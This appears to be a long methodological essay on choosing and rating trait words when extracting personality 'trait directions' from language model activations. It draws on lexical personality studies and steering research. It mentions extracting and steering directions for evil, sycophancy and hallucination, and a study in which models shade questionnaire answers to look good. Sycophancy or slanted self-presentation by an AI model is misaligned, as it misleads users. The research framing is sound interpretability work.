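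Fifteen graduate students sorted the adjectives into dispositions (*creative*, *stubborn*), temporary conditions (*anxious*, *exhausted*), social evaluations (*admirable*, *wonderful*) and physical appearance (*skinny*). They agreed well on these broad categories. Of the 500 adjectives, 183 were clearly social evaluations and only 89 were clearly dispositions, so excluding evaluative words removes a large part of everyday vocabulary.

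A community sample of 700 adults then rated themselves on the adjectives, and 201 students each rated an acquaintance. Saucier standardised each person's answers, so that people who favour high numbers would not affect the result, and analysed four selections:

- all 500 terms
- the 455 left after removing the clearest words for physical appearance
- 252 that can refer to dispositions
- 239 that refer to dispositions or temporary states

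For each selection, he extracted between two and ten factors and measured their stability in two ways. First, he measured how well the factors from a random half of the terms agreed with those from the other half. Second, he used the congruence coefficient, which measures how similar two factors are, to compare the factors from the self-ratings with those from the acquaintance ratings. The table shows the average of the two measures, where 1 is perfect stability.

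| Selection | 3 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors | 7 factors | 8 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 terms | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 455 non-physical terms | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 252 disposition terms | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 239 disposition and state terms | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Saucier concludes that five factors suit the two narrower selections and seven suit the two wider ones. The exact numbers are debatable. With the 252 disposition terms, six factors are almost as stable as five, and with all 500 terms, seven are only 0.04 more stable than five.

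The disposition and state terms gave the Big Five. The wider selections added a factor for attractiveness and another whose highest-loading words include *evil* (0.57), *good-for-nothing* (0.56) and *corrupt* (0.52). The same 700 people had rated themselves on the same form, so whether an "evil" factor appeared depended on which of their answers went into the analysis.

No Positive Valence factor appeared, although the 500 terms included 14 of the words that earlier studies had used to identify it. Nine of these, including *excellent* and *outstanding*, loaded most strongly on intellect, and the other five, including *impressive*, on attractiveness. Saucier argues that Positive Valence is a blend of the two and appears as a separate factor only when a list contains too few words for intellect and attractiveness. A factor that looks like pure goodness may therefore appear because the list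 has too few specific words for good qualities.

### Badness or rarity

Saucier attributes the factor with *evil* and *corrupt* at the top to how few people the terms describe, rather than to badness. *Homeless* (0.44) and *blind* (0.36) also load on this factor. They are not moral faults, but like *evil*, they apply to few people. Almost everyone gives such words the lowest rating, so a small number of people who answer differently can make them all correlate. The 20 terms with the most lopsided distributions of self-ratings all had loadings of at least 0.30.

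*Stingy*, *snobbish* and *careless* are plainly undesirable, so they would have loaded on the factor if it followed desirability, but their loadings were almost zero. The factor also disappeared from the self-ratings when Saucier repeated the seven-factor analysis without standardising each person's answers, though it remained in the acquaintance ratings.

Defenders of Allport and Odbert's rule had feared something close to this. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, describes their concern that words such as *awful* and *wicked* would produce a factor with no real content, reflecting only how people respond to extreme items. But by then he had evidence against this. He compared eight studies with wide selections of words, in seven languages, and found a matching factor in seven of the eight studies. In a sample of 520 people, the factor correlated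 0.55 with a scale of honesty and humility built from studies with narrow selections of words. The factor was also the best single predictor of lawbreaking, compulsive drinking and risky behaviour after drinking, though none of these correlations exceeded 0.3. He now thought that it described a tendency to violate moral standards and other people's rights, and suggested names such as "violativeness".

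The two accounts are compatible, since serious wrongdoing is uncommon. Rarity may explain why *blind* and *homeless* load on the factor, and a real difference between people may explain why the factor predicts lawbreaking.

Lopsided ratings cannot affect trait directions in the same way, because nobody rates a population of models. However, a chat model almost never shows traits such as *evil* and *corrupt* by default. If these traits share a direction, it could represent unusual behaviour as easily as bad behaviour. Researchers can separate the two by including unusual but harmless traits, such as speaking in riddles.

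### Evaluation without evaluative words

Removing the evaluative words eliminated the "evil" factor but not evaluation itself. When Saucier extracted only two or three factors, the results were nearly the same for every selection, with average correlations of at least 0.95 between matching factors. Some of this agreement must come from overlap between the selections (all of the 455 terms are among the 500, for example), but the solutions with more factors changed despite the same overlap.

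The first component before rotation was also stable, at 0.89 or more across samples and selections. A study of trait directions would report this component first. Saucier mentions it only in a footnote, where he lists *positive*, *confident*, *cheerful* and *optimistic* at one end and *insecure*, *negative*, *moody* and *selfish* at the other. He sees some affinity with general evaluation and with ego resiliency, the ability to adapt well to stress. The words suggest mood and self-esteem at least as much as morality. Still, the traits at the first end are better to have than those at the second, and the component remained even with words such as *evil* and *outstanding* left out. In his later review, he names a single dimension of socially desirable qualities, from good to bad, as one of the structures that vary least across languages.

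So there are two kinds of evaluative factor. The small kind consists of extreme words and appears only if the list includes them. The large kind runs through ordinary trait words, so removing the extreme ones does not eliminate it. Peabody and Goldberg (1989) studied the large kind in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*.

The researchers used 57 two-ended scales chosen to represent common English trait words. Dean Peabody had grouped 571 words by meaning, matched most groups with a group of opposite meaning, and taken one pair of antonyms, such as *warm–cold*, from each matched pair of groups. Every scale has a desirable end and an undesirable one, whereas in some of his other work Peabody separated what a trait describes from how desirable it is. The researchers analysed seven sets of ratings on these scales. In five, students described themselves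 or acquaintances, and in two, judges rated how similar the trait words are in meaning.

The Big Five appeared in all seven. The three largest factors were agreeableness, conscientiousness and surgency (roughly, boldness). Peabody and Goldberg showed that one can rotate these three into a dimension of general evaluation and two descriptive dimensions, assertive versus unassertive and tightly controlled versus loose. After this rotation, *responsible–irresponsible* loads 0.61 on evaluation, *bold–timid* 0.17 and *forceful–submissive* 0.05. The usual rotation spreads evaluation over all five factors, which hides this dimension.

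Peabody and Goldberg consider the selection of variables by far the most important influence on a factor structure. As evidence, they compare their list with one that Raymond Cattell drew up in the 1940s. Cattell's 35 scales include six for emotional stability and two for conscientiousness, while a representative list of that length would have about two and seven. In eight studies that used his scales or revisions of them, emotional stability explained 12 per cent of the variance on average and conscientiousness 8 per cent. When Peabody and Goldberg's students used the representative scales to rate people they liked and disliked, the figures were 4 and 14 per cent. Cattell had also replaced ratings of intelligence with an intelligence test. Later studies left the test out, and their fifth factor came to be called "culture" instead of "intellect".

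The size of the most evaluative factor also depends on who is being rated. That factor, Agreeableness, explained 13 per cent of the variance in ratings of people the students liked, 11 per cent for people they disliked, and 23 per cent when the researchers combined the two groups, even though the traits stayed the same. Extracting a trait direction involves a similar mixture when the examples of one end of the trait come from admirable characters and the examples of the other end come from villains.

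### A crowdsourced pool for a language model

Geng and colleagues studied a language model using a defined pool of traits from an online quiz, in which volunteers rate fictional characters on two-ended scales such as *cowardly–brave*. The data contain 77 million ratings on 499 scales that members of the public contributed.

The researchers kept a scale only if at least ten characters had average ratings near each end, so that it separated characters clearly. They removed scales about demographics, physical attributes, occupation and identity, along with stylistic categories such as animals and seasons. These rules left 414 scales, of which 385 yielded a usable direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did not exclude evaluative words, so the set includes *cruel–kind* and *debased–pure*. It also includes scales that psychologists would be unlikely to choose, such as *Coke–Pepsi*.

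The first component, competence, explained 37 per cent of the variance, the second, warmth, explained 22 per cent, and the third explained less than 10 per cent. The model's table of similarities among traits had a correlation of 0.765 with a table based on the human ratings, which shows that the model's trait directions are arranged much as people's impressions of characters are.

Near-synonyms could inflate this correlation, because any model that represents *friendly* and *warm* as similar would get those entries right. To account for this, Geng and colleagues linked any two scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more in either direction. They grouped all scales connected by a chain of these links into one cluster and left out every pair within a cluster. The correlation between the tables fell only to 0.708.

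This control supports the claim that the model resembles people, but it does not apply to the components. Their shares of 37 and 22 per cent come from all 385 scales, including near-synonyms.

The clusters are also far too large to consist of synonyms. The rule removed 15,297 of the 73,920 pairs among the 385 scales, so the largest cluster must contain at least 81 scales. If one cluster accounted for all the removed pairs, it would contain about 175. The clusters probably grew this large through chaining. *Friendly* may be close to *cheerful*, *cheerful* to *carefree* and *carefree* to *careless*, which would put *friendly* and *careless* in one cluster. Such large clusters make the control stricter than the comparison with people required. If the same rule were used to shorten a trait list, it could delete most of the factor under study.

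### Two evaluative axes or none

Neither component looks like morality in general, but Rosenberg and colleagues considered both dimensions good–bad axes. The analysis might therefore contain zero, one, or two good–bad axes.

Some of this disagreement is about description. If desirable traits tend to be both competent and warm, the direction halfway between the two components separates good from bad better than either component does. Because the components are uncorrelated, this direction accounts for the average of their shares of the variance, (37 + 22)/2 = 29.5 per cent, which is more than warmth's 22 per cent. "Two evaluative axes" and "one evaluative axis halfway between competence and warmth" would then describe the same arrangement, and a rotation like Peabody and Goldberg's would convert one description into the other. The first component need not be the evaluative direction, so a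 study that examines only that component can miss it.

To test whether there is an evaluative axis at all, researchers would need ratings of how desirable each end of each scale is, which Geng and colleagues do not report. They could then predict the difference in desirability between the two ends from the scale's loadings on the two components. If both loadings improve the prediction, both components reflect evaluation, and the prediction weights give the direction that best tracks desirability. If neither does, the components describe something else.

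Judging by the words, at least one of the two loadings would probably help. But the first component also has high loadings for *small-vocabulary–big-vocabulary*, *vague–precise* and *factual–exaggerating*. These traits could easily describe a writing style, so part of what looks like intellectual competence may be the difference between careful and careless prose.

The fictional characters could also contribute to the good-versus-bad factor. For each end of a scale, Geng and colleagues told the model to be one of the five characters whom people had rated most extreme. The examples of *cruel* presumably came from villains, who have other faults as well. On the 220 scales that worked with every method, the correlation with human ratings was 0.775 with characters and 0.635 with the trait word alone, so the match does not depend entirely on the characters. The researchers do not report components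 for the directions obtained without characters, which would show whether the factor is weaker without the villains.

### Centring when pole order is arbitrary

Geng and colleagues do not say whether they centred the component analysis, but an appendix shows that centring would have barely changed the two percentages. The average of the 385 directions is only 6.8 per cent as long as a typical direction, so subtracting it removes less than half a per cent of the total sum of squares (0.068² ≈ 0.0046). The researchers conclude that no common average direction dominates the set.

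That conclusion is correct for the scales as they stand, but it is not evidence against a shared evaluative direction, because the scales run in no consistent order. *Cruel–kind* goes from bad to good and *warm–cold* from good to bad, so any evaluative component they share tends to cancel in the average. If a coin toss decided the order of each scale, the average of 385 directions of equal length would typically be about 5 per cent (1/√385) as long as a single direction, however much the directions had in common. The observed 6.8 per cent is close to that.

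Suppose instead that every scale points towards its desirable end and has a loading of 0.6 on a shared direction g. The average is then about 60 per cent as long as a single direction and consists almost entirely of g. Centring would remove g, as it did for the list of ten undesirable traits. The same 385 scales could therefore show a large evaluative component after centring if only some point towards their desirable end, and none if they all do.

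Psychologists avoid this problem because they usually correlate traits across people. Peabody and Goldberg randomised which end of each scale appeared on the left of the form, then reversed scores where necessary so that a high score was always desirable. An analysis across people subtracts each scale's average over those people, so reversing a scale only changes the sign of its loading. Centring trait directions instead subtracts an average over traits, and that average changes with which end of each trait is treated as positive.

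Leaving the directions uncentred is therefore safer for two-ended scales. Researchers can still test for a shared evaluative component by pointing every scale towards the end that independent raters prefer. If this makes the average of the directions much longer, they share such a component. Geng and colleagues have released their processed data, so other researchers could run this test once they had the ratings.

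### Which pool, which exclusions and which synonyms

Researchers who want single words can start from *Personality Trait Descriptors* (2022), a dataset of 2,818 English trait adjectives that includes how many US adults know each one. A random sample of the familiar adjectives would be a defensible trait set. Adjectives are better than nouns here because, as Saucier notes, most nouns for types of people, such as *cynic* and *jerk*, are unflattering. Researchers who want two-ended traits with human ratings can use the quiz scales instead.

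Both pools describe people, but safety researchers also care about faults specific to AI systems, such as inventing a citation. Adding a dozen of these to the sample would tilt it towards faults again. A better approach is to compute the components from the pool alone and then measure how strongly each AI-specific fault loads on them.

The number of traits a study samples depends partly on how many responses it can generate. Geng and colleagues generated 150 responses for each end of each scale, or 115,500 for 385 scales. A hundred scales would need 30,000. Saucier recommends several hundred terms, because factors are more stable when each has many variables.

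Researchers should write down their exclusion rules before they extract a direction. Rules for familiarity and physical appearance are easy to set. Evaluative words are harder, because dropping everything that sounds like praise or blame removes most of the traits that a good-versus-bad factor is supposed to explain. On average, seven of Saucier's 15 judges classified a standard marker of agreeableness, such as *kind*, as a social evaluation, and only about four as a disposition.

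Words such as *terrible* and *awful* cause the opposite problem. They name no particular behaviour, so the responses to such a prompt might be rude, lazy or wrong, and averaging their activations would give a direction for general badness. A list with many of these words would have a good-versus-bad factor built in. The best solution is probably Saucier's, which was to keep both kinds of word in the pool, have judges classify them, and report the analysis with and without the purely evaluative ones.

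Extraction can then exclude traits that passed the written rules. When Geng and colleagues used the trait word alone as the prompt, they got enough clear responses at both ends for only 255 of 402 quiz scales. They lost 18 of the 54 scales with a morally harmful end because the model produced too few responses at that end. When they added a character's name to the prompt, they kept 385 scales and lost none of the 54 for this reason. A study should therefore report how many traits it lost at each level of desirability.

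Researchers can thin near-synonyms by meaning in two ways. Peabody grouped words by meaning and chose one pair from each group, so each meaning counted once. Lewis Goldberg sorted 479 words into 133 groups of near-synonyms and used a score for each group. The equivalent for a language model is to average the directions within each group, which keeps all the words and should also reduce noise. If researchers use correlations to form the groups, they should require all the words in a group to be similar to each other. Otherwise, two dissimilar words could end up in the same group because a chain of similar words connects them.

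Thinning also discards information about importance, because it counts each meaning only once. Under the lexical hypothesis, a quality with many words is one that people care about. The loss is serious in a study of how people see one another. It matters less for a language model, because a quality with more words in English need not take up more room in the model's activations. If thinning changes the order of the first two components, as it could for competence and warmth, then the order depended on vocabulary, and neither component should be called dominant.

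## Adding traits that are neither good nor bad

A random sample of trait words contains few neutral ones. In *An English list of trait words*, Britz, Rader and colleagues (2022) had 822 adults in the United States rate 500 trait adjectives from −3 to +3. The average ratings formed a cluster of bad traits and a cluster of good ones, with few in between. Researchers who sample traits from a dictionary therefore have to add neutral ones. Without them, any property that separates the good traits from the bad ones will explain the factor about equally well. Neutral traits help because many of these explanations predict different results for them.

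### Rating desirability before extraction

Researchers should collect desirability ratings before they extract any directions, so that the loadings cannot influence which traits they call neutral. Psychologists often collect such ratings when preparing an experiment. For *The Valence of Self-Generated (Status Updates) and Other-Generated (Wall-Posts) Information*, 70 British undergraduates rated 557 trait words from 0 to 6, and the researchers used the ratings to find positive, negative and neutral traits.

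Britz and colleagues collected about 200 ratings of each word's social desirability and about 200 of how positive or negative raters personally found it. The two sets of averages correlate at 0.99, so one question is enough for single adjectives. Only eight words changed sign between the two questions. *Eccentric*, for example, averaged +0.31 for personal feeling and −0.30 for social desirability.

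A trait's average rating can be near zero even when raters disagree about it. *Guarded* and *controlled* have almost the same average desirability (−0.10 and −0.06), but their standard deviations are 1.05 and 1.83. Many raters must have found *controlled* clearly good or clearly bad, perhaps because it can mean either self-controlled or controlled by someone else. *Guarded* is therefore the better neutral trait, and a study should require a small spread as well as an average near the midpoint.

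Language models can rate a long list of traits cheaply. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 100 personality statements for desirability on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. Each model rated every statement 30 times, in a new random order each time, and the two models' averages correlated at 0.993. "Don't talk a lot" (4.98) and "Keep in the background" (4.70) were rated close to neutral. The models also rated 100 adjectives from Britz and colleagues' list, and each model's averages correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings.

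The correlation of 0.95 with human ratings is less reassuring for neutral traits. Most adjectives are clearly good or clearly bad, so a model can get a high correlation just by putting each word in the right cluster. The human averages have a standard deviation of 1.68 points, so a correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical error of 1.68 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.5 points. People could therefore easily rate a trait that the models consider neutral half a point better or worse. Checking with a second model doesn't help much, since the two models seem to agree with each other more than with people. Models are good enough to screen a trait pool, but people should rate the traits that the models place near the middle.

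Rating traits for desirability does not take many people. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), three psychology students rated 300 questionnaire statements on seven-point scales without knowing the hypothesis or seeing any results. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.726 for their ratings of social desirability. The reliability of these ratings was 0.69 for a single student and 0.87 for the average of all three. By the standard formula, the average of ten raters would reach about 0.96.

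The students rated valence separately, with an alpha of 0.781. Plisiecki and colleagues define valence as how pleasant a condition is to have, and social desirability as how well it reflects on the person who admits to it. A private struggle, for instance, can be unpleasant without being discreditable. (Valence in this sense is not the same as tone.)

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models, and one component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in the models' scores. They then tested which properties of a statement predicted how strongly it correlated with this component. Taken separately, valence had a correlation of −0.32 and desirability −0.39. In a regression that included both, along with four other properties, the coefficient was −0.41 for desirability and only 0.03 for valence. Researchers who had rated only valence would have attributed the relationship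 to valence.

The component reflected more than desirability, since statements about inner experience also had a coefficient of 0.23, and all six ratings together explained only 22 per cent of the variation among statements. Although the data are questionnaire answers rather than activations, a study of trait directions could use the same design by rating each trait on every property that might explain the factor and putting all the ratings into one regression.

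### Whether verbosity, formality and humour are neutral

Verbosity, formality and humour are obvious candidates for neutral traits, but each has a problem.

People usually like humour, so it is probably mildly desirable, but the extraction prompts can change this. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) extracted a humour direction with prompts from Chen and colleagues. In one prompt, the model's main goal is "to amuse the user rather than just provide information". The resulting direction is for humour that gets in the way of an answer, which users would probably like less than ordinary humour. Raters should therefore see the prompts or some of the responses, as well as the trait word.

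The models rated not talking much as neutral in a person, but verbosity is probably a mild nuisance in an assistant. Raters should judge each trait as it would appear in an AI assistant.

Verbosity can also be hard to extract. One of the models Zeng and colleagues tested was wordy by default, and steering could hardly make it wordier. If a model is already wordy, its responses with and without the trait will be much the same, so the difference between them will be mostly noise. A noisy direction is nearly at right angles to everything else, so its loading will be near zero whatever the factor represents. A researcher could easily mistake that near-zero loading for evidence that the factor is moral.

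Researchers should therefore use steering to check that each neutral direction works. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports such a check for stylistic traits. The directions for formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten most effective in both models tested. Those for rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style were among the ten least effective.

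A formal style suits a letter to a court but is odd in a chat with a friend. If raters imagine different settings, their average rating may be near neutral, but the ratings will vary widely, as with *controlled*. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a setting where both formal and informal styles are acceptable, and using it for both the ratings and the questions that elicit the responses.

Habits that hardly anyone minds, such as using bullet points, are a safer choice. But a typical assistant has these habits too, so a study cannot use them to test whether the factor represents departure from the default. That test requires harmless traits that are unlike the assistant. Lu and colleagues compared three models' default activations with their activations for each character role. The least similar roles in Qwen included *poet* and *pirate*, which would work well as neutral traits, but those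 in Gemma and Llama included *fool*, *zealot* and *narcissist*, which are not neutral. The defaults also differ between models, with *calm* and *methodical* close to Gemma's and *patient* and *diplomatic* close to Llama's. A study should therefore measure each trait's distance from the default in the model it uses.

### Possible outcomes

Adding neutral traits lowers the percentage of variance that the first component explains, whatever the component represents, so the evidence for what it represents is the loadings rather than that percentage. The table assumes that the undesirable traits have high positive loadings.

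| Neutral traits | Desirable traits | What the factor probably represents |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Negative | Desirability, or something that closely follows it |
| High if unlike the default assistant, otherwise near zero or negative | Near zero or negative | Departure from the default |
| High | High | A product of the extraction procedure |
| Near zero | Near zero | Something specific to the faults, such as malice |
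| Some high, some negative | Negative | A style that the faults share with some neutral traits |

The first outcome supports the moral interpretation but does not prove it, because tone could produce the same pattern if the neutral traits also sound neutral. The main alternative is that the factor measures departure from the assistant's default character, which would also put kindness and cruelty at opposite ends. The pirate can help distinguish these two explanations. It is harmless but unlike the assistant, so it should fall near the middle if the factor is moral and closer to cruelty if the factor measures departure from the default.

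If traits of every kind have high loadings, the factor is unlikely to be about desirability. Hunter and colleagues found a similar result when training a model on virtues moved it the same way as training it on faults. If only the faults have high loadings, the factor may well represent something bad, but it is not a good-versus-bad factor because the good traits are not at the other end.

A mixture of high and negative loadings can average to zero and look like the first outcome, so a study should show the loading of every neutral trait. It should also include enough neutral traits to estimate their average loading precisely. If the loadings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of three traits extends about 0.75 in each direction, which is too wide to distinguish an average of zero from one of 0.6. With ten traits, it extends about 0.21.

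Centring changes what "near zero" means. Suppose ten undesirable traits each contain 0.6 of a shared direction g, and ten neutral traits contain none. The average is 0.3, so after centring the undesirable traits are at +0.3 along g and the neutral ones are at −0.3. The neutral traits now seem to be the opposite of the undesirable ones, but only because the average was subtracted. If the list also has desirable traits, researchers can instead check whether the neutral traits are halfway between the other two groups. Centring doesn't affect this check because it moves all three groups by the same amount along g.

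Neutral traits also need the same kind of contrast as the faults. Geng and colleagues subtract one end of a trait scale from the other, while Chen and colleagues compare responses that show a trait with responses that don't. If a formality direction is the difference between formal and informal answers, and both are equally far from the default, most of the departure from the default cancels out. Formality would then have a loading near zero even if the faults resembled one another only because they depart from the default.

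Izawa and colleagues' contrasting prompts all begin by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, but the one for *evil* then asks for kindness, the one for *humorous* asks for seriousness, and the one for *passionate* asks for a cool, detached voice. It would be better to use one plain baseline for every trait. A common baseline can make unrelated traits look similar, but the neutral traits would then show the same similarity, so researchers could tell that it came from the baseline.

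### Neutral rewording in personality questionnaires

The closest experiments to this test are on people. Psychologists at Lund University made existing questionnaire items more neutral, rather than adding neutral traits, and checked whether the general factor still appeared.

In theory the Big Five are independent, but people's scores correlate, and some psychologists attribute this to a general factor of personality. Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, examined three questionnaires and found that one general factor, related to social desirability, explained almost everything the five had in common. When they reworded the items of one questionnaire to sound less desirable, the general factor shrank and the five factors remained. People with little tendency to give desirable answers responded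 to both versions in much the same way, while those with a strong tendency answered them quite differently.

In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) tested whether untrained people could reword questionnaire items to make them more neutral. Seventy psychology students each rewrote ten items from a standard questionnaire. For example, "Love to help others" could become "Have a need to help others". Another 72 students rated how desirable the items were, and 127 people then rated themselves on a selection of original and reworded items. The first component accounted for 27.8 per cent of the variance with the original items and 19.8 per cent with the neutral ones. The average correlation between the five scales fell from 0.27 to 0.09.

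The new scales were less reliable, but this alone would lower correlations only slightly. Average reliability fell from 0.83 to 0.72, which would reduce a correlation of 0.27 to about 0.23. A better objection is that the average correlation fell partly because some correlations became negative. The correlation between openness and conscientiousness, for example, went from 0.02 to −0.27. Ignoring signs, the correlations among the neutral scales average 0.18, so the scales are still related, but they no longer all rise and fall together the way a general factor requires.

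Rewording might also have damaged the items in some way unrelated to desirability. Bäckström and Björklund (2016) addressed this in *Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?* They found that the general factor was robust in a standard questionnaire and unreliable in a neutral one. When they made the neutral questionnaire evaluative again, the factor came back. This is the strongest evidence in the series that evaluative wording causes the factor.

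In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, Bäckström and Björklund (2020) repeated the comparison with 200 standard items and 120 neutral ones. Fifty students rated the items' desirability from 1 to 9, with about 29 ratings per item. The self-ratings came from 1,167 people on the internet, 367 of whom answered every item.

| | Standard items | Neutral items |
|---|---|---|
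| First component's share of variance (2013) | 27.8% | 19.8% |
| Average correlation between the five scales (2013) | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Average desirability, from 1 to 9 (2020) | 6.55 | 5.67 |
| Correlation between an item's desirability and its relation to the evaluative factor (2020) | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The last row is equivalent to plotting loadings against desirability. Neutral items vary less in desirability than the standard items (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.99), but that difference alone would only reduce a correlation of 0.72 to about 0.61.

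The way the researchers defined the evaluative factor may be another weakness. They subtracted people's scores on the neutral scales from their scores on the standard ones, so the two kinds of item contribute to it differently. They also estimated a general factor from the standard scales alone, and its loadings correlated 0.79 with the desirability of the scales. When they tried to fit the same model to the neutral scales, they got no solution until they constrained it, and the resulting factor had very little variance and a mixture of positive and negative loadings.

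### What carries over to activations

These results come from people rating themselves, and Bäckström and Björklund's explanation depends on the fact that people may want to look good. They imagine two equally extraverted people, one of whom also considers how admirable each item sounds. That person scores higher on every desirable scale, and differences of this kind between people make the scales correlate. This explanation does not carry over to trait directions, because they are not computed from self-ratings.

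Language models show something similar when they answer questionnaires. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, nine models answered as 50 invented people, once honestly and once to make a good impression. Answering to make a good impression produced significantly more desirable scores in all 45 combinations of model and Big Five trait. When the models had to choose between equally desirable statements, the change was significant in only four combinations. But these are a model's answers about a character, and its activations do not necessarily reflect a wish to look good.

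The human experiments show that evaluative wording can produce a general factor, but they leave open whether it does so in activations. If undesirable traits share a direction in a model, the model may really represent them as bad. That would be a finding about the model, whereas psychologists who see the general factor as a response bias want to remove it.

Researchers could still rewrite the trait descriptions and prompts in less evaluative language, extract the directions again, and see whether the first component shrinks. They could then restore the original wording, as Bäckström and Björklund did in 2016. However, rewording can weaken or change the trait itself. For example, needing to help others is not quite the same as loving to. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only responses that the judge scores equally high for the trait.

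### The closest language-model studies

No language-model study seems to have tested traits rated as neutral alongside desirable and undesirable ones to find out what a shared factor means. Several have extracted some of the traits such a test would need, though.

Izawa and colleagues extracted directions for *evil*, *sycophancy* and *hallucination*, along with *humorous*, *passionate* and *loser* (a defeatist who gives up easily). They then identified which attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) contributed most to each direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same three heads in one layer were among the top contributors for all six traits, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had three such heads. Disabling the most important heads in Qwen sharply reduced the traits and had little effect on coherence or general knowledge.

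This suggests that a model uses many of the same components to express a joke and a cruel remark, so traits can have something in common other than badness. However, a single head can produce many different directions, so the result does not show that *humorous* and *evil* have similar directions. The cosines the researchers use to locate the heads don't show this either, because they compare one trait's direction at different layers.

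Zeng and colleagues' 19 general traits are closer to what the test needs because they include *loquacious* and *conscientious* as well as *angry* and *sycophantic*. In the model where loquaciousness had little room to increase, *angry*, *hyperbolic* and *apathetic* were among the traits that steering increased most. Exaggeration is hardly a moral fault, so distance from the model's usual behaviour may explain this ranking better than badness. However, the ranking only covers the effects of steering and does not show how similar the directions are.

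*PERSONA* reports cosines between trait directions but no desirability ratings. *Calm* is close to *dependable* and has a cosine of −0.71 with *careless*, while *outgoing* is close to *careless*. Desirability would explain the first two results but not the third, because being outgoing is at worst neutral. An axis from restraint to impulsiveness would explain all three, and would also fit Lu and colleagues' first component, which runs from *methodical* to *mercurial*.

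If neutral traits turn out to share the factor, subtracting it from every direction to study what remains could distort those directions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports overlap between some of the Big Five directions, such as agreeableness and openness. Forcing all five to be at right angles made steering much less effective, so the researchers did this only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Some of what the directions share therefore seems to be part of the traits themselves.

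## Pairing traits so that content and evaluation come apart

Neutral traits can show that a factor runs from bad traits through neutral ones to good ones, but not whether it follows desirability or tone, because the two usually rise and fall together. Adding more traits like formality, which is near the middle on both, does not separate them.

Extraction prompts can tie desirability and tone together even more tightly. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) lists the instructions behind an "impolite" direction. One is to be direct and blunt without softening the language, which many people would welcome in a review of their work. Hardly anyone would want the model to follow another, which is to assert its superiority and be condescending. The direction averages over both, so a high loading for "impolite" could come from harsh wording or from contempt.

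The remedy is to include traits that are good on one property and bad on the other. In the 1960s, psychologists worked out how to do this for a related pair of properties: what a trait word describes and how favorable or unfavorable it is.

### Peabody's pairs

*Cautious* and *rash* describe different behaviour, but they also differ in how much the speaker approves of it. In a 1967 monograph, Dean Peabody separated content from evaluation by finding a favourable and an unfavourable word for each kind of behaviour.

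| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids risks | cautious | timid |
| Takes risks | bold | rash |

Judges read one trait and rated which other traits the person probably had. For example, a judge might be told that someone is *cautious* and asked to rate that person on a scale from *bold* to *timid*. A judge who goes by content will lean towards *timid*, because timid people also avoid risks, while one who goes by evaluation will lean towards *bold*, because *cautious* and *bold* are both compliments. Peabody concluded that such inferences depend mainly on content and less on evaluation.

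Two scales with opposite pairings also let researchers calculate the two parts of a judgment. Let c be how risk-averse a rater thinks someone is, and e how favourably the rater sees that person. A rating towards *cautious* on the *cautious–rash* scale is c + e, and a rating towards *timid* on the *timid–bold* scale is c − e. If the ratings are 2 and 0, their average gives c = 1 and half their difference gives e = 1.

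In *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, Peabody (1968) used 14 such pairs of scales. Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines judged their own group, each other's group, Americans and Japanese. They tended to disagree about how good the two local groups were but to agree about what each group was like. For example, one group might call people thrifty while the other called the same people stingy. A single *generous–stingy* scale would have mixed their agreement about what a group was like with their disagreement about how good it was.

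In 1970, Rosenberg, who had led the 1968 study that found two good–bad axes, and Olshan disputed Peabody's conclusion that content comes first. They argued that people have a strong tendency to infer good traits from other good traits and bad traits from other bad ones. Anderson and Sedikides describe a similar view, in which the main dimension is evaluative and the next is dynamism, a blend of activity and potency.

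The choice of words may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), Peabody's extension of the study, the 1967 list omitted adjectives whose content he could not separate from their evaluation, including words for achievement and affiliation. *Kind*, for example, is hard to match with a word that condemns the same behaviour. The 1967 words, mostly about impulse control and assertiveness, also seem less evaluative. In Peabody and Goldberg's later data, scales of those types load 0.34 on general evaluation on average, compared with 0.47 for affiliation and conscientiousness.

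The 1984 study added the missing words, bringing the total to 120 traits and 55 scales. A factor analysis of the scales now mixed content with evaluation, although Peabody could rotate the factors into general evaluation and several descriptive dimensions. So a paired list can show that content and evaluation can be separated, but it will probably underestimate how much evaluation matters in ordinary vocabulary. The same is true of a paired list of model traits, because it has to leave out traits such as cruelty that have no favourable name.

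The two traits in each pair also match only roughly in content. In Peabody and Goldberg's analysis, *cautious* and *timid* point in directions 45 degrees apart on the two descriptive dimensions. Caution is mostly self-control, while timidity is mostly a lack of assertiveness.

### Thirty quadruples

*The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation* (Pettersson, Turkheimer and colleagues, 2012) used this design to test the general factor of personality. Some psychologists think the factor exists because evolution favoured socially desirable traits, but people who score high on it may simply agree with flattering descriptions of themselves.

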